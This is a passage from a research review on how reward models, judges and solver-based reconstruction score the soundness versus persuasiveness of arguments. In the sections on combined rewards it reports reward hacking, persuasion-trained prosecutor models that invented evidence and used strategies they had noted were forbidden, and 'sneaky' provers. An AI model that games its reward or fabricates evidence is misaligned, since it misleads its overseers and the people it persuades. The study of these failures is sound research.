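|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the best result of the 20 leading models when the right and wrong responses matched in style, but it did slightly worse than chance when the wrong response was more elaborate. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the right response was plainer. Another model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

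These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also tests for wrong answers and unsafe responses, so its scores are little evidence of whether a model detects weak support for a conclusion. It is also unclear how well the scores predict the results of training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and later performance, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

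In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompted judges can tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, which is closer to cogency. Some edits made a claim too strong, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by removing "may". Other edits were harmless and changed only the formatting, word order or formality. The judges graded each version, and the researchers set a cutoff for each judge so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

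On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that made the claim too strong. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%. Most earlier tests of judges measured only how often the verdict survived harmless edits, and a judge that gave every text the same verdict would score 100% on that measure.

The judges were especially poor at detecting removed hedges, changing their verdict in 21.0% of cases, compared with 44.5% when a quantifier was strengthened, such as from "some" to "all". The low rate for hedges fits the preference for unhedged answers that other studies found in judges and reward models. But because of the cutoff, a judge that lowered its grade only slightly in response to a problem would count as having missed it. All seven judges were also fairly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of late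 2026 may be more sensitive.

### Why fallacy datasets don't fill the gap

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) explains why most fallacy datasets can't be used as they are to test a scorer for sensitivity to soundness. They contain too few sound arguments that use the same pattern as a fallacy. An appeal to authority, for example, can be good evidence, but a detector that has only learned to recognise such appeals will flag them all, and testing on these datasets will rarely expose the error. Two annotators examined 183 texts that four datasets class as free of fallacies and found only three sound arguments of this kind.

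Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote a sound argument on the same topic with the same pattern of reasoning. Three annotators checked 56 of those based on CoCoLoFa, the collection of news comments by Yeh's team, and confirmed 53 as valid in the everyday sense. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 30 of the 53 (56.6%) as fallacies, compared with its usual false-alarm rate of 16.6%. With so few arguments, the true rate could be from about 43% to 70%. The result doesn't depend entirely on machine-written text, because the classifier also flagged 7 of 13 such arguments written by people, compared with 21 of 110 arguments with other patterns.

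As a control, the language model wrote arguments on the same topics with a different pattern. The classifier labeled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matches the new pattern and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. Singh and colleagues conclude that it has learned which pattern an argument uses but not whether the argument uses it correctly. That goes too far, because any detector that wrongly flags an argument will probably name the pattern it contains. The classifier also did not flag 23 of the 53 valid arguments (43%), whereas a similar one that Yeh and colleagues trained on the same data did not flag only 11% of real fallacies. The classifier therefore seems to have some ability to tell good uses of a pattern from bad ones, though much less than its usual false-alarm rate suggests.

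The evidence about prompted models is mixed. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to name a fallacy or answer "none", it flagged 37.6% of the new sound arguments and 24.1% of the dataset's own non-fallacious comments. When it only had to say whether there was a fallacy, its flag rate was 7.7 points lower for the new arguments than for the dataset's comments.

A contrast set should therefore keep the pattern of reasoning the same in both versions, as the two arguments about the 40 streets do. Otherwise, a scorer could pass by giving low marks to every appeal to authority. Singh and colleagues wrote their arguments from scratch because a lightly edited fallacy keeps words that a classifier may associate with fallacies. But writing from scratch changes more things at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in score.

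### Training on matched pairs

Matched pairs can also be used as training data. Before that study, its lead author tried this in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of valid and fallacious arguments and added them to CoCoLoFa's training data. The table compares detectors trained with and without the pairs. The first two rows are based on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit.

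| Result (%) | CoCoLoFa only | With the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments flagged | 64.0 | 26.7 |
| Fallacies missed | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test | 86.2 | 86.6 |

The false alarms fell by more than half, while the score on the original test hardly changed. Someone who looked only at that test would have thought the pairs made almost no difference.

It isn't clear that the pairing caused the improvement. Singh didn't train a detector on the same number of extra arguments without matching them. Some of the pairs also cover fallacies that CoCoLoFa leaves out, such as false cause, so part of the gain may come from training on new types. The results are from a single training run. The pairs might also help an argument quality scorer, but the experiment only tested a yes-or-no detector.

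### How a contrast set can mislead

Some of Singh's examples are easy to tell apart without considering the evidence. One valid argument is "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry." The fallacious version concludes that he "must be a terrible guitar player". A model could learn to reject silly conclusions, or to associate "must" with fallacies and "probably" with good reasoning.

Edits can also change more than intended. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without altering their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. For about two thirds of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought one version claimed more than the other. A filter reduced that share to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so much about padding that the researchers dropped those edits.

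Removing one surface cue from a test can leave another. In RewardBench, another test of reward models, the designers tried to keep the right responses from being longer than the wrong ones, but Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter response is correct 59.7% of the time. A simple model given only features such as length and punctuation chose correctly on 62.4% of RewardBench pairs and 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Crossing content with style, as RM-Bench does, therefore seems to make such cues less useful for picking the right response.

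*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two ways to check for stylistic traces. One is to train a classifier on style alone and see whether it can tell the better responses from the worse. The other is to reword every response and see whether the reward models' preferences stay the same. For arguments, it would also help to make half of the pairs by repairing flawed arguments and half by breaking sound ones, so that the edited version isn't always the flawed one.

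Disagreement among experts limits which flaws a contrast set can include. The two linguists who labelled CoCoLoFa comments agreed fairly well on slippery slopes (kappa = 0.68) but poorly on false dilemmas (0.27) and hasty generalisations (0.21), and one found more fallacies overall. Comparing two versions may be easier than deciding whether a single text is fallacious. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 when making such comparisons. Researchers can also drop disputed pairs, but the test then contains only clear-cut flaws, so a scorer that passes may still miss subtle ones.

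Once a test is public, developers can train on it or release whichever version of a model does best on it. RM-Bench has been public since 2024, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses it to evaluate new reward models. Keeping some pairs private and replacing them regularly would help. Most of the edits for Gardner and colleagues took one to three minutes each. At that rate, a thousand edits would take 17 to 50 hours, plus the time needed to confirm that each one made the argument worse.

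Even a private test can only reveal failures. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a model that passes a contrast set may still go wrong on nearby examples that nobody wrote. This is a bigger problem when a system trains on the score, because of the risk of reward hacking. Developers could partly address this by repeating the audit during training, each time with new sets of four versions based on the system's latest arguments.

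## Can soundness be scored by reconstructing an argument and checking its premises?

A contrast set can show that a scorer misses bad reasoning, but it doesn't provide a better scorer. One option is to replace the scorer's overall impression with a method taught in critical-thinking courses. Students write out an argument's premises and conclusion, add any unstated premises, and then examine each premise separately. Philosophers call the first two steps argument reconstruction, and language models can now do much of this.

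### One argument, step by step

The plain speed-limit argument concludes that lowering the limit from 30 to 20 would probably make the walk to school safer. Its three stated premises don't prove this, since traffic could move to a side street without a pavement. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise that links the stated ones to the conclusion. The probabilities in this table are made up.

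| Premise | Possible evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian hit at 20 miles per hour is much less likely to die than one hit at 30 | Crash records | 0.95 |
| Many children walk to school along these streets | A count on a school morning | 1.00 |
| Most drivers slow down at least a little when a speed limit drops | Speed measurements from other streets | 0.90 |
| Unstated: if all this is so, a lower limit will make the walk safer | Results from similar towns | 0.90 |

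A program called a solver can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises by adding the conclusion's denial to them and checking for a contradiction. Here it finds one, so the argument is valid. Without the unstated premise, it wouldn't find one. Unlike a win under PERSUASIO's dialogue rules, this result doesn't depend on a debater's willingness to concede.

The last step is to combine the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a rule for valid arguments, where a statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability:

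uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the premises' uncertainties

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that any premise is false is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false. In the example, that sum is 0.05 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.75, which is high enough to justify the argument's "probably".

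The probability is exactly 0.75 only in the worst case, where no two premises are ever false together and any false premise makes the conclusion false. If the premises are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77, which raises the minimum slightly. The conclusion may also be true for reasons the arguer never mentioned, so a low result means that the argument gives little support, not that the conclusion is unlikely.

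### The cost of stating assumptions

Multiplying probabilities introduces its own bias by favoring arguments that state fewer premises. An argument with ten independent premises, each 95% likely, scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The same argument with only two of those premises stated scores about 0.90, although it still depends on all ten. A system trained on this score would learn to hide its assumptions, which is the opposite of what O'Keefe would call responsible arguing.

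Filling in the unstated premises of every argument before scoring helps. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3,175 arguments with a system called GAAR. The arguments had about eight premises on average, 41% of them unstated. The unstated share was 52% in a 2010 debating handbook and 38% in arguments written by GPT-5 models, so a scorer that counted only stated premises would give the handbook an unfair advantage.

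Even when the list of premises is complete, an arguer can score lower for giving an extra reason. Suppose a campaigner argues that drivers will slow down because the police will enforce the new limit and the town will build speed bumps. Each is 80% likely, and either would be enough. Adding the two 20% uncertainties guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 60%, less than the 80% for mentioning just one reason.

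The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined rule that weights each premise's uncertainty by how essential the premise is. The campaigner's conclusion is still supported if one reason fails but not if both do, so each reason gets a weight of ½ and the guarantee returns to 0.80. If the two reasons are independent, the right figure is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96, so the refined rule removes the penalty for a second reason but doesn't count the support it adds.

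Multiplying probabilities over GAAR's reconstructions would make this problem worse. When an argument isn't deductive, GAAR adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The argument then needs every premise to be true, even if the arguer offered them as separate reasons.

### What reconstruction systems can do

Betz and Richardson (2021) built an early system, *DeepA2*. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on artificial arguments to supply missing premises and translate the result into logical formulas for a solver. About 70% of its reconstructions were valid. When they tried 16 different sequences of steps on each text, at least one produced a valid argument for almost every text.

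The solver accepts all of GAAR's reconstructions, compared with 81% of those from GPT-5.2 when simply prompted at its highest reasoning setting. This is partly because GAAR revises each reconstruction until the solver accepts it. A model judge compared how faithful the two systems were to the original texts and preferred GPT-5.2's version 48.8% of the time, excluding ties. So GAAR's reconstructions are more often valid, but about as faithful as GPT-5.2's.

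*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) also scores the premises. Its arguments are criticisms from peer reviews of AI papers, such as a complaint that an experiment lacks a comparison. A model reconstructs each criticism, a solver checks that the reconstruction is valid, and a model judge checks that it still matches the original. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to ten times. People and models then rate the truth of each premise from 1 to 5.

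Ryu and colleagues tried two ways of combining the ratings. The first, a weighted average, can hide a false premise. With equal weights, premises rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4, even though an argument that needs all four is unsound if one is false. The second method rejects an argument if any premise gets a 1 or 2. This is closer to the logical definition of soundness but more sensitive to rating mistakes. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, the method will reject about a third of sound arguments with eight premises.

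Rating premises separately brought models closer to the human experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them rose from a kappa of 0.12 on whole criticisms to 0.40 on the weighted averages of premise ratings, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.35. However, the experts' scores in the second comparison were also averages of their premise ratings. The gain therefore shows that models and people agree more when both rate premises separately than when both rate whole criticisms, but not that the combined score is better at finding bad criticisms.

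### Translation can repair a mistake

A solver's verdict depends on how accurately the argument was translated into logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such translation, notes that solvers are reliable but need precisely formatted input. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical translation errors that can produce a wrong verdict. A model may invent a premise, drop the symbol for "all", or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated words.

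The most worrying reconstruction errors for scoring soundness are those that improve the argument. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean rejected the faulty statement, so the system kept revising it and fixed the error, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

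*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a check that needs no answer key. A model translates a text into logic, back into words, and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can catch meaning lost in translation. But if the model corrects a mistake in the text during the first translation, the later translations will copy the correction, and the two formal versions will match.

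### Can a charitable reader rescue any argument?

Students of argument reconstruction learn the principle of charity, which is to choose the strongest plausible reading of a text. This is sensible when the aim is to learn from an opponent, but it can hide flaws that a soundness score should detect.

The polished speed-limit argument infers that lowering the limit saves lives from one year without a child's death in the next town. A strict reader would supply the premise "if no child dies in the year after a change, the change saved lives", which is false. A charitable reader might instead supply the premises that drivers slow down when limits drop and that slower cars kill fewer pedestrians. These are probably true, but they come from the plain argument. They also support the conclusion without the next town's record, so GAAR's solver, which deletes premises that no proof uses, would remove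 that record. The polished argument would then get a high score for reasoning it never contained.

Betz and Richardson call their system "maximally charitable" because they trained it to turn any text into a valid argument, however fallacious the original. It also couldn't check whether the premises it added were plausible. They did find that different reconstructions of a text tended to agree more when the original argument was valid. But classifiers that used such clues were only 10% more accurate than chance at telling whether a conclusion followed from its premises, contradicted them or was independent of them.

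*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) tests whether adding unstated premises helps a solver classify pairs of statements as supporting, contradicting or unrelated. The 420 pairs come from short real arguments. In one pair, the premise is that landfills smell and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. A model added the unstated premise that odour is a negative environmental impact. The solver's accuracy was 43% with no added premises, 51% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33% for guessing.

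However, Feng and Hunter told the model beforehand whether each premise supported or contradicted the claim, and asked it to explain the link. No premises were added to the unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes justify a relation it has been given, but not whether it would decline to justify a bad inference.

GAAR has two safeguards. A model judge checks that each reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises, and should flag one that omits the next town's record. Another step looks for fallacies before reconstruction, so that the system doesn't repair them. But this means a language model has already judged the reasoning before the solver runs. The two arguments about the 40 streets would be a good test of such safeguards. If a system repairs the version without the lottery, both will get the same score.

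Even faithful readers can disagree about which premise an argument leaves unstated. Betz and Richardson give two reconstructions of an argument against destroying human embryos. Both start from the premise that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings. One adds that an embryo is an innocent human being, and the other adds that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing an embryo. Both reconstructions are valid, but a reader could find one added premise more believable than the other. A scorer could report the range of scores across several reconstructions instead of a single number.

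### Arguments that aren't proofs

*Conductive Argumentation, Degrees of Confidence, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (2014) argues that much of the arguing people do doesn't fit the requirement that a conclusion follow with certainty. Adding a catch-all premise lets defeasible arguments pass the solver's check, but their uncertainty remains in that premise.

A scorer can instead skip the solver and estimate how likely the conclusion would be if the stated premises were true, then multiply this by the probability that they are all true. For the speed-limit argument, that is 0.90 × 0.855, or about 0.77 again. If the town learns that drivers already use the side street as a shortcut, the 0.90 might drop to 0.60, which would lower the result to about 0.51 even though the probability of the stated premises hasn't changed.

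Critical questions can help with the estimate. Argumentation theorists have catalogued them for common patterns of everyday argument. For an appeal to expert opinion, they include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. For the polished speed-limit argument, a relevant question is how many children died on the next town's roads in earlier years. If none did, the argument loses its only evidence.

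Language models can write such questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 hand-labelled examples and tests 11 models. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a related competition. The entry gives a model the standard questions for each pattern in a text, then has a "very strict" judge pick the best three. Neither project produces a soundness score. A strong and a weak appeal to expert opinion raise much the same questions, so the score has to come from the answers, which often aren't in the text.

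Strict soundness isn't always enough, either, because a sound argument can still mislead readers. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, imagine a fact-checker whose only evidence is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will rise by 10% for "either France or some other European countries". A solver would pass this claim, but readers would take it to mean that other countries might be affected. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) calls such mismatches between formal validity and everyday acceptability "gap cases".

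Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers would infer from a claim, and lowering the claim's score for each inference that the facts don't support. They haven't tested this. The penalty would matter most in training, because a system rewarded for passing the solver's check could learn to mislead people with claims that are technically true.

### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

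Some systems score a claim by weighing many short arguments instead of reconstructing one. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, combine a neural network with an explicit rule in this way. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a second model gives each a score between 0 and 1. The rule combines the scores on each side:

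strength of a side = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

The claim starts at 0.5, and its final strength is

0.5 + (support − attack) / 2

The system labels a claim true if its strength is at least ⅔, false if it is at most ⅓, and uncertain in between. Suppose there are two arguments that a lower limit would make the walk safer, with scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Their combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the only argument against the claim is the one about the side street, with a score of 0.4, the claim's strength is 0.75 and the verdict is "true". A second objection with a score of 0.5 would raise the combined attack to 0.7, lower the strength to 0.6 and change the verdict to "uncertain".

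This rule gives credit for separate reasons, but it can give too much. Five arguments that score only 0.3 each have a combined strength of 0.83, slightly more than one strong objection at 0.8. The prompt asks for unique arguments, but the rule can't discount repetition, so five rewordings of the same argument could also reach 0.83. The rule therefore encourages padding, unlike multiplying premises, which discourages people from saying more.

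Freedman and colleagues trained the scoring model on claims labelled true, false or uncertain. If the rule gives a claim the wrong strength, training adjusts the argument scores to bring that strength closer to the label. The table compares this with other methods, all using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The first set has 750 claims from existing collections, and AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims. The last column comes from a separate test in which GPT-5 wrote better and worse arguments for the same side, and it shows the correlation between the scores and the intended order of quality.

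| Method | Accuracy, first set (%) | Accuracy, AVeriTeC (%) | Agreement with quality order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63.5 | 45.4 | – |
| Model answers directly after fine-tuning on labels | 65.9 | 44.6 | – |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5 | 40.6 | 0.88 |
| Arguments, scores trained on labels | 67.7 | 46.0 | 0.71 |
| Arguments, scores also trained on quality order and consistency | 58.4 | 46.6 | 0.92 |

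Training on labels raised the verdicts' accuracy to about that of direct answers from a fine-tuned model. A user can also see exactly how each argument affected the verdict, which isn't possible with direct answers. Training the model that writes the arguments added little.

But the same training made the scores worse at ranking arguments by quality. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the machine-written training data may be partly responsible. Belief bias is another possible cause. Suppose a true claim has one supporting argument and no objections. Raising that argument's score from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the claim's strength from 0.65 to 0.95, closer to the label, even if the argument is the one about the next town. The scoring model receives both the claim and the argument, so it can reduce its error by giving high scores to any support for claims it already predicts are true. Adding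 a penalty for misranking restored the quality order, but on the first set it also erased the gain in accuracy.

The system doesn't look up evidence either, so a confident invention gets a low score only if the model recognises it as false.

### Values and wording

Some premises can't be checked against evidence. The plain speed-limit argument needs no such premise because it concludes only that the walk would be safer. The polished one ends with "We must lower ours now", which also requires a premise about values, for example that children's safety matters more than a few minutes of drivers' time. Freedman and colleagues left out claims of this kind, such as "We should ban lotteries." In the peer-review study, Ryu and colleagues attributed 36% of the disagreements between models and experts about unsupported claims to value judgements or a lack of reasons. A scorer could check the factual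 premises and list the value premise separately, so that readers can decide whether they accept it.

Reconstruction should also reduce the influence of rhetoric, because it removes the grieving parent and the insult to opponents before anyone rates the premises. But a model still has to read the original text to find the premises, and persuasive wording has led model graders to give high marks to wrong mathematics. Such wording might lead a model to treat the inference from the next town as too obvious to check. The rater should therefore see only the plain list of premises and the evidence.

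Freedman and colleagues' scoring model evaluates each argument as written, and is prompted to judge whether the argument makes "a compelling case" as well as whether it is accurate. Training made the model less sensitive to wording. When GPT-5 rephrased an argument without changing its meaning, scores typically varied by about 0.11 before training and 0.07 to 0.09 afterwards. But those rewordings weren't meant to persuade. Before anyone uses such a score alongside a reward for persuasion, they should check whether polished wording can still raise it, for example with the audit that compares plain and polished versions of sound and flawed arguments.

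## Would separate rewards for reasoning and rhetoric solve the problem?

A developer who wants arguments to be both sound and persuasive could score cogency and effectiveness separately, then combine the scores into one reward. Much depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose the plain speed-limit argument scores 0.9 for cogency and 0.5 for effectiveness, while the polished one scores 0.5 for cogency and 0.95 for effectiveness. The table shows the rewards for these made-up scores under three rules.

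| Rule | Plain | Polished | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.70 | 0.725 | Polished |
| Effectiveness, but only if cogency is at least 0.7 | 0.50 | Rejected | Plain |
| Effectiveness minus 0.3 per fault, if the judge finds one fault | 0.50 | 0.65 | Polished |
| Effectiveness minus 0.3 per fault, if the judge finds two faults | 0.50 | 0.35 | Plain |

Giving cogency 55% of the weight in the average would put the plain argument ahead. But under any weighting, a system can still make up for worse reasoning with better rhetoric, and training will tend to raise whichever score is easier to raise.

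A minimum bar on cogency blocks that trade, but doesn't reward further improvements in reasoning once an argument has cleared it. A high bar may also reject every attempt early in training, leaving the system nothing to learn from. The bar also depends on an accurate cogency score. If random errors in the score have a standard deviation of 0.1, an argument whose true cogency is 0.5 will clear a bar of 0.7 about 2% of the time. With 16 such arguments, there is a 31% chance that at least one will clear it.

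A penalty works only if someone lists the faults in advance and the judge notices them. The polished argument has two obvious faults, a false cause and an attack on its opponents' motives, but it still wins if the judge misses either one. A speech that gives no reasons might contain none of the listed faults and so avoid the penalty.

### Penalising a prosecutor's faults

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their Old Bailey prosecutors, which had learned to invent evidence when the reward depended on the juror's belief. The mildest was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and listed the 11 that the prosecutor must never use. Before any training for persuasion, guidance reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model. Guidance combined with fine-tuning on 614 fault-free transcripts reduced it by 16% to 45%, depending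 on the model and on who had written the transcripts.

These gains faded as the models trained for persuasion, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts still behaved somewhat better. The prosecutors noted in their written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, but used them in their speeches anyway.

For each misaligned strategy that the auditor model found, the team then subtracted 0.3 from the reward. The stubborn juror started 10% sure of guilt, so the reward for persuasion was at most 0.9, and three such strategies would cancel it out. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

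| Starting point | Model | Misaligned strategies | Shift in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Guidance | 8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts | 4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts | 8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked but had a drawback. In the original training, which didn't include it, the shift in belief grew by about 76% for the 4B model and more than doubled for the 8B model.

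The penalty mostly removed coercion, such as telling the juror how sure to be. Distortion, which includes inventing and misrepresenting evidence, was harder to remove, and it is the more serious problem for soundness because it gives the juror false premises. The form of the penalty may partly explain why distortion was harder to remove. The auditor marked each strategy as used or not used, so inventing six pieces of evidence drew the same penalty as inventing one. Penalizing each invented claim would fix this.

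The same model supplied the penalties and counted the faults afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to produce faults that it misses. The human check of the auditor is somewhat reassuring, because it included transcripts from penalised models. The improvement also carried over to a different juror model and to the house-viewing and nutrition settings.

Another remedy was to train the prosecutors to tell real evidence from invented evidence, including real items with one detail changed. They became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Fabrication was still rewarded, so recognising a false claim gave them no reason to leave it out.

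### A bar on correctness

An older experiment shows that a bar can also cause trouble during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems while a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. The prover was instructed to be either helpful, meaning right and convincing, or "sneaky", meaning wrong and convincing. In each round, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution from earlier rounds.

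One reward gave the helpful prover the verifier's score for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. The other put convincingness first, giving −1 to any solution that was less convincing than average. A more convincing solution gained its margin above average if it was right and lost that margin if it was wrong. A wrong solution 0.2 above average therefore got −0.2, which was better than the −1 for a right solution that was less convincing than average.

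Training nevertheless went better with the second reward. With the bar, the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. They acknowledge that better training settings might have made the bar work.

Their results also support rewarding persuasion. A prover trained only to be right solved the most problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. A prover trained with the convincingness-first reward solved more problems than it had at the start, and people given 45 seconds per solution could still judge its work about as well as before. When the verifier keeps learning from its mistakes, clear reasoning seems to become a good way to convince it.

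As in the DeepMind debates, "right" refers only to the final answer, so a solution with a faulty step can clear the bar.

### Rewards without a soundness term

Some designs remove or limit one feature of style without measuring reasoning. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs that together predict people's preferences. They trained one output to track response length and the other to be unrelated to it, then discarded the first and used the second as the reward.

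The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had preferred the shorter response, the new model agreed with them 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still worse than guessing. Despite the low correlation, there may also be a length bias among responses to the same prompt, as in the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues re-examined.

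*ODIN* puts everything people liked other than length into a single "quality" output, so it doesn't separate good reasons from a confident tone. The method would also be hard to extend to rhetoric in general, because there is no measure of rhetoric comparable to a word count.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained persuaders with 3 billion parameters to anticipate a listener's objections. The main reward for a successful reply is

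reward = rise in agreement / (1 − agreement before the reply)

If agreement rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the reply has closed half of the remaining distance to full agreement and earns 0.5. Smaller terms cover layout, repetition and length. A reply 100 tokens over the limit loses 0.05, which closing another 5% of the distance would offset. The reward does not depend on truth or soundness, although the prompt forbids unverified information.

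The trained Llama model raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points across three listener models and three sets of topics, compared with 12 before training and 13 for GPT-4o. The similarly trained Qwen model also argued more responsibly in some ways. It made more concessions, answered more objections in advance and relied less on rhetoric and authority. It offered slightly more evidence too, but the reward was the same whether that evidence was real or invented.

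### A composite reward for scientific argument

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, come closer to rewarding soundness. They trained small Llama models on tasks such as classifying evidence for a scientific claim and replying to peer reviewers. Their reward combines a weighted sum with a kind of bar:

reward = (weighted sum of four scores) × gate

The four scores are for a correct answer, for reasoning that is consistent and supports the answer ("faithfulness"), for reasoning that draws on the source text, and for format. The gate lowers the reward if the reasoning is short or covers little of the source. The coverage part of the gate never falls below 0.5, so reasoning that shares nothing with the source can still keep half of the reward. The gate also doesn't check how good the reasoning is.

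Faithfulness is the score closest to cogency, but removing it improved many of the results. Accuracy at detecting evidence rose from 71% to 99.5%, while the F1 score fell from 43 to 33, probably because the model gave nearly every example the label that is correct for 98% of them. That doesn't explain why, without the faithfulness score, the model also got a better F1 score for finding claims and wrote replies to reviewers that were closer to human ones. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the automatic measures, and they kept the faithfulness score. Without people to judge the arguments, we can't tell whether that score made them sounder.

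### One reward counted twice

All of the combination rules depend on the cogency score measuring something that the effectiveness score doesn't. Suppose the polished speed-limit argument impresses a rater so much that they give it 0.9 for cogency. It then meets the threshold, and its average rises to 0.925. If every cogency rating works like this, both rewards measure the same thing.

The correlation of 0.81 between the experts' cogency and effectiveness scores can't show whether this has happened. A better test compares that correlation with the scores' reliability, meaning how well ratings from one panel correlate with ratings of the same property from a new panel. If the two scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent,

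reliability of the gap between the scores = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

When reasoning and rhetoric scores have a correlation of 0.81 and each has a reliability of 0.90, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.47. That falls to 0.21 if each score's reliability is 0.85, and at 0.81 the gap is only measurement noise. Developers need a reliable gap to identify arguments whose rhetoric is better than their reasoning.

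Training may also exploit a stylistic feature sooner if it tends to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a model judge's score whenever a response had a certain irrelevant feature. They then measured how strongly that feature was associated with success early in training, using an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses. These are the results for an instruction-following task:

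| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The pattern is based on only six runs across two tasks, and in two further runs the model never exploited the bonus. If the pattern also holds for arguments, a model will learn to exploit a confident tone sooner when confident arguments usually have better reasons.

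The cogency reward can avoid counting the same impression twice if it relies on something that doesn't change when the wording becomes more convincing, such as the Old Bailey evidence list or the mathematics answer key. For arguments about public policy, the nearest substitute is to check each premise separately.

### Can a rubric keep the scores apart?

Developers can also replace the overall rating with a rubric, a list of specific, weighted criteria. A model judge checks every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. Three of the strongest models of early 2026 then checked the judges' verdicts.

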